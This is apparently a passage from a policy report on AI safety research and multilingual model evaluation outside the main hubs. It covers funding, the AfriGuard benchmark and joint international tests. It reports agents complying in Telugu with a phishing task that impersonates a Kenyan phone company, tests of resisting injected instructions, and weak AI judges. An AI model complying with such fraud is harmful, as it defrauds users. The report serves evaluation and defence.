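A model may be able to avoid part of the conflict by describing local opinion without adopting it. It could tell the woman how her husband's family might react, what the law says and where she could get help, then leave the decision to her. Results from Wedgwood and colleagues give this approach some support, because three of their four models predicted local answers better than they played a local person. But the predictions were still often wrong, and a caricature of her neighbours' views could mislead her as badly as a foreign opinion. Leaving the decision to her also somewhat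 favours individual choice, which is one of the values in dispute.

How much a model's defaults matter depends partly on whether its advice changes what people believe and do, which none of these studies measured. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers in Kano to different versions of a chatbot for a year and compare their views on work and marriage before and after. The fear that models will make cultures alike would be less pressing if the versions made no difference. If they did, writing a model's defaults would influence people rather as writing a country's schoolbooks does, and Nigerians would have a much stronger claim to a say in them. Researchers should report women's and minorities' answers separately, because a citywide average could again hide the people with the most to lose.

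## Safety research communities outside the main hubs

Testing a chatbot in Hausa or Dagbani takes people who know the language, the local dangers and the ways AI models fail. Small groups with some of this knowledge now work in cities such as Buenos Aires, Nairobi, Cape Town and Chennai. Their contribution to the legitimacy of global AI institutions depends on whether they find things the hubs miss and last long enough for anyone to rely on them.

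### Knowledge the hubs lacked

Some of the best recent evidence comes from *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which tests models in ten African languages, including Hausa, Twi and Wolof, with about 2,000 prompts for each. Each scenario is set in a country where people speak the language and comes with two harmless and two harmful requests, so a model cannot pass by treating every mention of an ethnic conflict as dangerous. Three native speakers checked each scenario and labelled each prompt.

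Guardrail models screen requests before a chatbot answers them. Nearly half of those tested scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. About half the prompts were harmless, so tossing a coin would have scored about 50%.

Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because they wrote poorly in the language of the request. If someone asks in Wolof how to make a bomb and the model replies with gibberish, a test that counts harmful answers will score the reply as safe. A newer model that writes better Wolof could give a harmful answer to the same request.

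The project relied heavily on tools from the hubs. Grok 3, a model from the American company xAI, wrote the scenarios and prompts, and Google's software produced the first translations. The two lead authors work at Saarland University in Germany, and only seven of the 23 authors list an institution in Africa. But the project needed people who knew the places, many of whom live elsewhere, and 13 of the authors belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages.

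Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said at a summit in India that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A model that translates word for word could miss an emergency.

Unrecorded harm is also hard to study. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, told an African panel at the same summit that searching AI incident databases for "Africa" leads to entries about African Americans (Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026)).

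Other research from outside the hubs has little to do with where its authors live. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from ten AI judges, each scoring a different quality, such as truthfulness. The trained combination explained 58% of the variation in a set of ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average. Four of the six authors were in Buenos Aires, Bogotá or São Paulo, but the ratings came from an AI model playing 14 characters, including a professor and a child. The paper is evidence that Latin American researchers can contribute to the hubs' technical agenda, though a team in London could have done the same work.

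### Three strategies in Latin America

In June 2026, a Brazilian researcher mapped the region's work on catastrophic AI risk and found people pursuing three strategies. Some fit in by joining the laboratories, fellowships and think tanks of rich countries. Others build in parallel so that the region has its own models and computers. A few try to reshape the field by remaking the hubs' methods for local needs. The researcher prefers reshaping and compares it to *antropofagia*, the Brazilian modernists' idea of devouring foreign culture to make something new.

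LatamGPT, an open model coordinated from Chile, is the clearest case of building in parallel. Its main aims are sovereignty and representation. The mapper found no systematic safety tests of it. MiJaBench, a Brazilian test of how well models protect different minorities, is the mapper's best example of reshaping.

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) began in 2024 and has more than 250 people in its online community, according to its *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*. Sixteen volunteers run the hub. More than 80 people have taken its courses, and its six-month research fellowship is growing from six scholars to fifteen. Fellows work 20 hours a week for $600 a month. Members have published work on monitoring a model's written reasoning, using debates between AI systems for oversight, and making tests for weapons risks more robust, often through weekend hackathons and conference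 workshops.

BAISH has helped place five people in full-time safety jobs and 20 in outside fellowships and training programmes. Not all of these people leave the country, although the pattern looks like brain drain. Eitán Sprejer, a co-founder of BAISH, listed a Buenos Aires address on his paper alongside his affiliation with Apart Research, an international research organisation. Remote jobs can keep experts in a country even when a foreign organisation sets their priorities.

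The mapper found no permanent university laboratory in Latin America with its own professors and computing power for technical safety research. BAISH lists a sister organisation, FAIR, that does safety research at the University of Buenos Aires, so the claim depends partly on what counts as a laboratory. A group that works in weekend sprints will still struggle to spend three years on one problem.

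### Two closures and a weekend in Bogotá

Two of Latin America's best-known programmes had closed by June 2026. Condor Camp was active by 2022 and ran residential courses on existential risk for Brazilian students. The AI Futures Fellowship brought people to ITAM, a university in Mexico City, for eight weeks in early 2024 (*Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*).

Local interest can continue after a programme closes. AI Safety México ran two hackathon hubs in 2026, after the fellowship had ended, and reported that prior experience mattered less than its organisers had expected.

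Apart Research's 2026 hackathon, with hubs in 17 cities across the Global South, gives a rough idea of how much untapped talent there is. Teams had 48 hours to write a short report. In Bogotá, 179 people applied, 33 came and 25 submitted work. Most had never done safety research, according to *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

The Bogotá hub produced 11 of the 216 reports, about 5%, but three of the roughly 11 reports that judges ranked in the top 5%. These rankings are better evidence of the hub's performance than its two prizes, because the organisers reserved three of the six top prizes for Latin America. Results elsewhere were uneven. New Delhi submitted 21 reports and had two in the top 20%, compared with four for an average hub of that size. No team from San Francisco or London took part in these hubs, so the results cannot show how newcomers in Bogotá compare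 with newcomers in those cities.

The event cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, excluding the organiser's unpaid time. The organiser, who had a full-time job, considered that time the main constraint, because participants wanted to continue but nobody was paid to help them. BAISH has the same problem, and its directors have donated money to pay a part-time operations manager because their earlier grants could not cover salaries.

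### Kenya and South Africa

Kenya's ILINA Program trains African students and graduates to research AI and other global risks. It began in about 2022, since it had run for two years when ILINA Program (2024) advertised the next round. It offered fellows $3,500 each that year, and a later proposal, ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, raised this to $12,000. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and lectures at a Nairobi law school, according to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*.

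ILINA's alumni have gone to a governance fellowship in Britain and to the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico, which Abungu advised. When the Mexican programme closed, young Kenyans too lost one of their routes into the field.

ILINA's agenda has come to focus more on Africa. The 2024 programme covered animal welfare, pandemics and AI. For the fifth round, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* begins with African AI policymaking, including how to turn test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for governments. This shift is reshaping in the Brazilian mapper's sense, although the projects must still serve AI safety objectives.

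Condor Camp held a course in South Africa for 24 people in November 2024, and participants went on to found small safety groups at two universities. According to results posted on Manifund, an American site where projects raise money, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to joining the field fell from 15 to eight during the course, while the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. The training seems to have removed the knowledge barrier for some participants and made more of them aware of funding as an obstacle.

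AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the fellowship accepted about one applicant in a hundred. The ten fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, which is under the full American travel ban. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives visa barriers as one reason for choosing Cape Town and puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. A programme outside the hubs can therefore bring together people who could not meet in Berkeley, although most of this fellowship's mentors worked in North America or Europe.

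The University of Cape Town has a more permanent project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which it launched with the Global Center on AI Governance on 28 September 2025. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, and names the Canadian and British governments' aid programmes as funders. According to Digital Watch, the university has also announced a scheme to share computing power with researchers across Africa, which would reduce their dependence on foreign machines.

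Smaller groups have far less support. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer project, taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished the course. With 29 days left to raise $5,000, it had received nothing (Kyalo, in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*).

An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, estimates that no more than about ten people in Africa do AI safety work. That may be close if only work on catastrophic risk counts, but it is clearly too low under a broader definition, since a single paper, *AfriGuard*, has seven authors at African institutions.

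### India and the Global South network

Unlike these groups, India started with a large government AI programme, strong technical universities and local companies that build models. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced a national safety institute in January 2025. The institute has a "hub and spoke" design in which universities and companies take on individual projects, so it does not need a large staff of its own.

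Twenty months later, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) treated the job as undone. That is a little unfair, because the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) had reported eight responsible AI projects in March. But six days after the opinion piece, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed out that India lacked its own benchmarks (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026).

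The budget helps explain the slow start. The IndiaAI Mission, the institute's parent programme, has about 103 billion rupees over five years. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the institute may at first draw on the 200 million rupees set aside for "safe and trusted" AI, which is a little over $2 million, or 0.2% of the total. By the figures in Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the mission has already spent more than 45 times as much on subsidised computing for Indian companies and universities that build generative models. The government cut the mission's budget for 2025–26 from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion.

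Indian researchers have also tried to build capacity with other countries. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, with five founding partners:

- Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation
- the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, in Chennai
- the Global Center on AI Governance, which also helped found the Cape Town hub
- ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute
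- the International Innovation Corps

The network planned five projects for its first year, covering tests in many languages, a classification of gender-related harms, rules for government purchasing, evaluation methods (including ways to study effects on jobs), and health information systems. The purchasing project could be especially useful to countries without a safety institute. A health ministry that cannot test a frontier model before release can still refuse to buy a product that fails a test in the local language.

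Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the network "timely but also late", according to Digital Watch. He also complained that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the centre in Chennai, worried that several similar networks were starting at once, and he wanted them to coordinate rather than compete. Coordination matters because a few organisations, such as the Global Center on AI Governance, supply people to more than one of these networks.

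### Singapore and China

In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, so the institute started with existing staff and public money. Singapore also funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, which local researchers can test without asking an American company for access.

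China has the strongest safety research base of any country outside the main hubs. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that Brian Tse founded in Beijing in 2020, advises companies and publishes research. It also wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance began in 2024 under Yi Zeng, whose team produced the index of countries' readiness. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, and acts as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

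These organisations could all build on an existing field. Chinese universities already published thousands of articles on AI safety in the broad sense, and Chinese developers had advanced models that needed testing. China has the expertise of a hub but attracts few people from countries without such expertise. A writer who divides their time between London and Beijing sees few foreigners moving to Beijing for safety work the way they move to Berkeley.

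### Which groups last

The groups differ so much in age and purpose that their survival rates mean little. Still, their early support suggests some patterns:

| Group | Began | Main early support | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, Beijing | 2020 | Private social enterprise | Helps write risk frameworks |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | By 2022 | Foreign philanthropy | Closed |
| ILINA, Kenya | About 2022 | Foreign philanthropy | Reached a fifth round |
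| AI Futures Fellowship, Mexico City | 2024 | University host | Closed |
| BAISH, Buenos Aires | 2024 | Volunteers and small foreign grants | Growing, with few paid staff |
| Singapore's institute | 2024 | Government and university | Member of the International Network |
| Beijing institute | 2024 | Chinese state and research bodies | Published a global index in 2025 |
| India's institute | 2025 | Government, universities and companies | Some projects, small budget |
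| CnAISDA, China | 2025 | Government, universities and laboratories | Links Chinese bodies with foreign ones |
| African Hub, Cape Town | 2025 | University, Canadian and British aid | Offers student places |

No group backed by its own government has closed, but the oldest became a safety institute only in 2024, and none has yet had to keep its funding through a long period of political indifference. India's experience also suggests that a government can keep an institute open without giving it enough money to do much.

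A university's name does not guarantee that a programme will last either, since the Mexican fellowship ended despite its association with ITAM. Degree courses and permanent teaching posts probably protect a research community better than a visiting programme does, because the university has its own reasons to keep them. Local model developers may also help, but in this small sample they matter most where the government also funds safety work, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the funding.

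Foreign philanthropy has supported one programme that closed and another that is still running. ILINA and BAISH have kept going partly because their leaders have other income or work unpaid. This makes a group cheap to run but vulnerable if one or two people burn out or move away.

Groups seem to last when a local institution pays at least one senior person to stay. This need not take much money. BAISH asked for $45,000 to employ the equivalent of two and a half people for six months. At that rate, the two largest known grants to Condor Camp would have paid for the same team for more than ten years.

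### Foreign money and local trust

Those two grants came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It recommended $301,197 for Condor Camp in June 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp*) and another $652,465 the following year (Good Ventures' *Condor Camp*), for a total of $953,662. The Brazilian mapper estimated that the foundation had spent roughly $800,000 on building the safety field in all of Latin America. That estimate must be too low, unless much of Condor Camp's money went to its work in South Africa.

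A field that relies on one funder is fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the effective altruism movement lost a major source of money, and organisers across Latin America cancelled their plans. Other foundations also became slower and more cautious for a time.

Foreign funding can also make local institutions suspicious. The mapper writes that they are wary of appearing to serve someone else's agenda. A former Condor Camp organiser recalled hearing that professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico had warned newcomers that AI safety was unscientific and resembled a doomsday cult. This evidence is anecdotal, and no survey has measured how foreign funding affects trust in these groups. The controversies around effective altruism at the time may have damaged trust more than the nationality of its donors did.

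Grant terms can add to the suspicion. Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 for a fellowship "focused on effective altruism and longtermism", the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. A Kenyan official who read that might wonder whether the fellows' policy advice started from Kenya's problems or the donor's philosophy. BAISH could face the same question in Argentina, where it hopes to start a think tank to advise local politicians.

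Defenders of this funding reply that the work would not exist without it. The evidence mostly supports them for work on catastrophic risk. The mapper found no funding specifically for AI safety at the national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile or Mexico, and the East African volunteers had still raised nothing a month before their appeal was due to close. Refusing American money might make a group more trusted, but the group might not survive without it.

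The reply is weaker for work on languages and discrimination. MiJaBench came from a Brazilian federal university, and Manacá's safety training came from a national laboratory. Governments and universities outside the hubs sometimes fund safety research when it addresses a problem they already recognise. Foreign donors therefore have more influence over which kind of safety research grows than over whether any exists.

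Funding from foreign governments has the same problem as funding from foundations. The Cape Town hub depends on British and Canadian aid, and Britain also runs one of the institutes whose findings African researchers may need to challenge. A mix of funders would help, because no single donor could close a group by withdrawing. Local money would help more, even in small amounts, because it would show that someone in the country wants the work.

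The importance of a group's funding source also depends on what the group is trying to do. Anyone with the right language skills can check the *AfriGuard* prompts, whoever paid for them. A claim to represent Kenyans on an international panel is much harder to check, so a government or public that distrusts the donor has more reason to distrust the representative.

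## What countries gain from joint testing of AI models

A government that distrusts foreign-funded researchers can send its own experts to test AI models alongside other countries' institutes. Kenya has done this through the International Network, which has published reports on three joint tests since late 2024. The reports describe what most members did, so they are the best available evidence on whether joining gives a country a say in how evaluators test AI.

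### Ten members, three tests

The international network of AI safety institutes lists ten members (nine countries and the European Union), but other counts differ. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven and place both Kenya and Singapore in the Global South, whereas speakers at the launch of the Global South network mentioned only Kenya, according to Digital Watch. The confusion may partly come from how the institутes' network formed. Germany and Italy signed the 2024 Seoul statement that led to it, but Kenya became the final member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

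The official list of ten members matches the records of the tests. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries per person, so its influence is weak evidence of what poorer countries can expect. It therefore makes sense to treat Kenya as the only member from the Global South.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the first joint test, which was a pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the multilingual part of the second test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which tested AI agents that use software tools to carry out tasks.

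| Test | Subject | Languages | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B's maths, reading and multilingual ability | 14, in the multilingual part | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two models' responses to harmful requests; a separate part on hacking | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
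| July 2025 | Two agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information; a separate part on hacking | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Singapore, United Kingdom |

All three tests were mainly about how to test models, and the pilot showed that differences in method can change a model's score. The three lead institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, but Singapore first scored it at 89.9% and the US at 96.4%. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team, which had spent more time refining its instructions to the model, got the highest score.

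The people who set up a test can therefore change a model's score by almost ten points. The pilot also showed the value of having several institutes run the same test, because the teams found the maths error by comparing their results.

In the second test, human annotators judged about 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10–15% of those in English. The agents in the third test did much worse, passing 46% and 23% of tasks on average, but Seah and colleagues caution that the two tests are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful task, ignore malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or handle a harmless task safely.

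### A framework for judging control

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a way to work out how much control an evaluator has. (Adan also wrote the 2023 case for including the Global South.) Their framework comes down to five questions:

1. Who has design authority, the power to decide what to test and how? It has two levels. Framework authority covers what counts as harm, how to score answers and how to analyse results. Content authority covers only the tasks, data or languages that go into someone else's framework.
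2. Who has infrastructure authority? Evaluators have it if no provider can withdraw their computers, data, money or model access during the funded period.
3. On what terms can the evaluator use the resources? Access includes how long the arrangement lasts, whether it is renewable, and whether the evaluator runs the models or only sees their answers.
4. Is the evaluation good enough? Adequacy requires both technical rigour and a good fit with the place where people will use the system.
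5. Can the evaluator choose what to test, run it, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval? This is independence.

Suppose a team in Accra writes medical questions in Dagbani and tests a chatbot with free credits from the company that built it. The team decides how the test is designed, and its questions fit the setting well. But the company controls the infrastructure and can let the credits expire, so the team is only partly independent.

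The answers to the first two questions produce four configurations:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator controls the design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Others control the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Independence is "constrained" in the first configuration because a shortage of money or staff can still limit the work. "Extractive collaboration" also covers evaluators with a partial role in the design. The label implies that these evaluators are being exploited, which a division of tasks can't prove by itself.

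### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues selected twelve evaluations from more than 200 candidate sources and applied the framework to them. The evaluations dated from 2022 to 2025 and concerned African languages, institutions or users.

| Design | Infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | The February 2025 joint test; a study of medical models' cultural bias; a fetal ultrasound study | None in the joint test; not rated in the others |
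| Shared | External | Kenya's part in the July 2025 joint test | Minimal |
| African-led | External | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages | Partial |
| African-led | Shared | InkubaLM, a small language model | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests; SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets | High |
| African-led | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Rated only for the critique and the review |

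A shortage of computers does not explain every case. In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and a team in Spain did all the analysis on one consumer graphics card. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with no dedicated funding, relying on their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

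Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence. This follows largely from their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and they acknowledge the overlap, but it is greater than they suggest. They rate a project as partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a team that designs its own tests on borrowed infrastructure will get that rating almost automatically.

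The ratings also depend on how the researchers classified funding. They counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, but credits from a technology company as only partly its own. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, got a high rating although an American foundation paid for its computing. If the researchers had counted grants that might not be renewed as partial control, only one of the two high ratings would remain.

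None of the five projects that benchmarked models' abilities had documented computing power beyond its current project, a result that depends less on the definitions than the others do. A team may therefore be able to test this year's models but not next year's. Researchers could test the framework better by following such teams for several years to see which keep working and whether any company withdraws access after an unwelcome finding.

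### Who did what in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues then examined whether work is divided similarly among mostly rich countries. Ten members and three tests would give 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the third, so there are 29. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven records have no role listed, leaving 22 with one.

| Member | Tests led | Tests with a lead or new design role | Tests in which it ran models |
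|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, every member that led a test also ran models in it. Japan may be an exception. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third lead of the July 2025 test, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Japan running models in it.

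Running the tests does not guarantee a role in designing them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025. The office has no recorded role in designing those tests.

### Kenya's growing role

In February 2025, Kenya's team judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. Singapore ran the models and wrote the annotation guide. By July, Kenya was also designing part of the test. It wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools that agents needed to attempt them. Kenya's team also helped analyse the hacking results. Apart from the leads, France was the only other member to contribute new tasks.

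Kenya's ten tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud section, and at least one exposed a fault relevant outside Kenya. That task asked an agent to pose as a worker at Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to change their M-PESA PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, a language of southern India.

Kenya had authority over the content of the tests but not over their framework. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own method, and neither report describes Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence as minimal and see the joint tests as an example of Png's paradox of participation, in which newcomers contribute but do not control the money or the agenda.

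However, Kenya may be able to do more on its own than this rating suggests. Anyone can download the two models from the multilingual test, and Singapore put the prompts and scoring measures in a public toolkit. The full set has about 700 prompts per language. If each answer took 30 seconds, generating answers from both models in one language would take about 12 hours. Kenya could rent a suitable machine and would not need Singapore's permission. It could not test an unreleased frontier model this way, because only the developer can grant access.

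### Was the division between North and South?

Canada's role makes national wealth a less convincing explanation for how the work was divided. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models in any of the tests. Like Kenya, it translated prompts, judged answers and wrote language analyses, but it had a smaller role than Kenya in design.

Canada did slightly more than their table implies. In the July 2025 report, the Canadian team describes using Granite Guardian, a small model that screens prompts for harm, as an extra check on the Farsi and Telugu tasks. Canada did not run the agents, but it did run a model it chose itself. That leaves Kenya as the only member with no record of running any model.

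It is unclear from the documents whether either country chose its role. Canada's team included people who knew Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, so it may have preferred to specialise in languages. Kenya may have lacked computers, or may have been happy to let Singapore do the work. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out. For its next test, the network could also offer every member computing time and direct access to the models, then publish which members accepted.

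A member can also influence the network without running its main tests. The network finished its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), around July 2026. At about the same time, Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an open question in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute. Canada's covered what information evaluators should share. Kenya was not among them, so it has yet to gain this kind of influence.

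### Where automated scoring failed

People take a long time to read every step an agent takes, so evaluators often use another AI model as a judge. The July 2025 test compared two of these judges with human annotators. Across most types of task, the judges disagreed with the annotators most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The table combines figures from the reports' main findings and language sections. Most of the ranges show the difference between fraud tasks and tasks involving sensitive information.

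| Language | Analysed in July 2025 by | Disagreement with humans, February 2025 | Larger judge, July 2025 | Smaller judge, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | 38% | 42% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Hindi | Singapore | Not tested | 25–27% | 44–52% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | 34–52% | 45–65% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 22% | 27% |
| French | France | 8.3% | 10–20% | 14–34% |
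| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 9–25% | 16–28% |
| English | Singapore | 5% or less | 12–20% | 16–34% |

Mandarin looks worse here than the three languages that Seah and colleagues single out. The Australian team attributes part of the disagreement to answers its annotators could not classify. The overall comparison excludes such answers, which probably explains why Mandarin ranks better there.

The AI judges did very poorly in Kiswahili. Kenya's annotators passed about 35% of the agents' attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Both AI judges disagreed with the annotators at least that often. The published pass rates are still usable because they come from the human annotators, but an evaluator who relied on these judges to save money could badly misjudge an agent's safety in Kiswahili.

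Adan and colleagues point out that the judges performed worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over them. They do not claim that lack of control caused the errors, and there are good reasons to be cautious about drawing that conclusion. Singapore, which had the most control, analysed the Hindi results itself. In February 2025, disagreement was highest for Japanese, the language of one of the leads, at 18.9%, while Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement.

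The choice of judge more directly explains some of the errors, since the smaller judge's developer says the model supports only English. The agents' behaviour also mattered, because one agent often responded to harmful requests in Kiswahili by asking for more information, which is hard to classify as refusal or compliance. The smaller judge disagreed with humans on 53% of that agent's attempts at fraud tasks, compared with 22% of the other agent's.

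India is not a member of the network, although Hindi has about 600 million speakers. Members can supply Hindi or Telugu speakers, as Singapore and Canada did, but those speakers may not know the latest frauds in Delhi or Hyderabad.

### Which remedies would help

Adan and colleagues propose that each participant should:

- lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it
- receive models and computing power directly
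- have written access terms that last several years
- work with automated judges that someone has checked in each language
- be free to publish separately and reuse the tasks and tools

By their assessment, Kenya's role in July 2025 partly met three of these five conditions and fully met none.

Checking the judges in each language would address the scoring errors most directly, without changing who controls the tests. Kenya's team asked for more annotators fluent in Swahili and for judges tuned to the language. Evaluators would need to mark about 370 answers by hand to estimate a 40% disagreement rate to within five percentage points. This is manageable, since Kenya's team had 312 to mark in July 2025.

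The Canadian team suggests adding a safety filter. One such filter, Granite Guardian, flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the sensitive-information prompts in Telugu. But the team doesn't report how often the filter would block ordinary requests, so its practical value is unclear.

Direct access to models would let Kenya check Singapore's work, much as the three institutes in the pilot checked one another's. Such checks would benefit every member, since the main agent results in July 2025 came from a single run for each language and model. They would not fix the bad scores in Kiswahili, because Kenya would get the same scores if it ran the same tests with the same judges. The network can easily arrange direct access to models that anyone can download, but not to unreleased ones.

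Leading the work on a type of harm would give Kenya framework authority, which it has not had so far. But results would be hard to compare if ten members scored answers in ten ways. To prevent this, the network could keep a common core and let each member design one additional section. Kenya would also need enough staff. Adan and colleagues estimate that four of the July 2025 report's authors came from Kenya and 12 from Singapore.

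Staff and computers need steady funding, so this is probably the most expensive part of the plan. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. They want international bodies to fund institutions like it for several years at a time instead of paying for separate projects.

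The right to publish and reuse materials would cost much less and could also help countries outside the network. For example, Ghana's health ministry could translate the prompts from the February 2025 test into Dagbani and try them on a released model. But those prompts cover crime, privacy and similar harms, so the ministry would still have to write its own questions about malaria.

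## Whether broader expert panels are more trusted

Joint tests of AI models require computing power and model access that Kenya mostly lacks. Reviewing published research requires neither, so a scientific panel can more easily include people from countries without their own evaluators. Supporters of broad panels expect this wider membership to make governments and publics trust the findings more.

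### Two panels with the same leader

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, is also one of the UN Scientific Panel's two co-chairs.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | The chair's team recruits the writers; about 30 governments and a few international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommended 40 applicants and the General Assembly appointed them |
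| Where they come from | No national quota for writers; advisers' countries include Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | 37 countries, with at most two members of any nationality |
| Who pays | Britain, whose AI Security Institute houses the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Who approves the text | The chair and writers, after comments from the advisers | The members, by "broad consensus" |

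Neither panel gives governments a veto. The advisers on the International AI Safety Report can comment on drafts but cannot block them, and the UN says its Scientific Panel does not need UN approval for its findings. The panels therefore differ mainly in who picks the experts and who funds the work.

The two panels have the same leader, but they differ in their assignments as well as their members. The General Assembly asked its panel to cover both AI's opportunities and its risks, while the British-led report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. The UN panel's findings on farming, culture and children may therefore reflect its instructions more than its membership.

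### Where the UN panel's members come from and where they work

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel's 40 places. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked for a balance of regions and sexes and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer. The table groups members by listed country and main workplace, based on the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

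| Region | Members by country listed | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia and the Middle East, including Türkiye | 12 | 8 |
| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Split between regions or not stated | 0 | 6 |

Counted by workplace instead of nationality, the panel has three times as many North American members and at most half as many African ones. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is in Zürich. Only two members are listed as American, but at least seven work in the United States. The resolution allows this because it limits how many members can share a nationality or employer, but not how many can work in one country.

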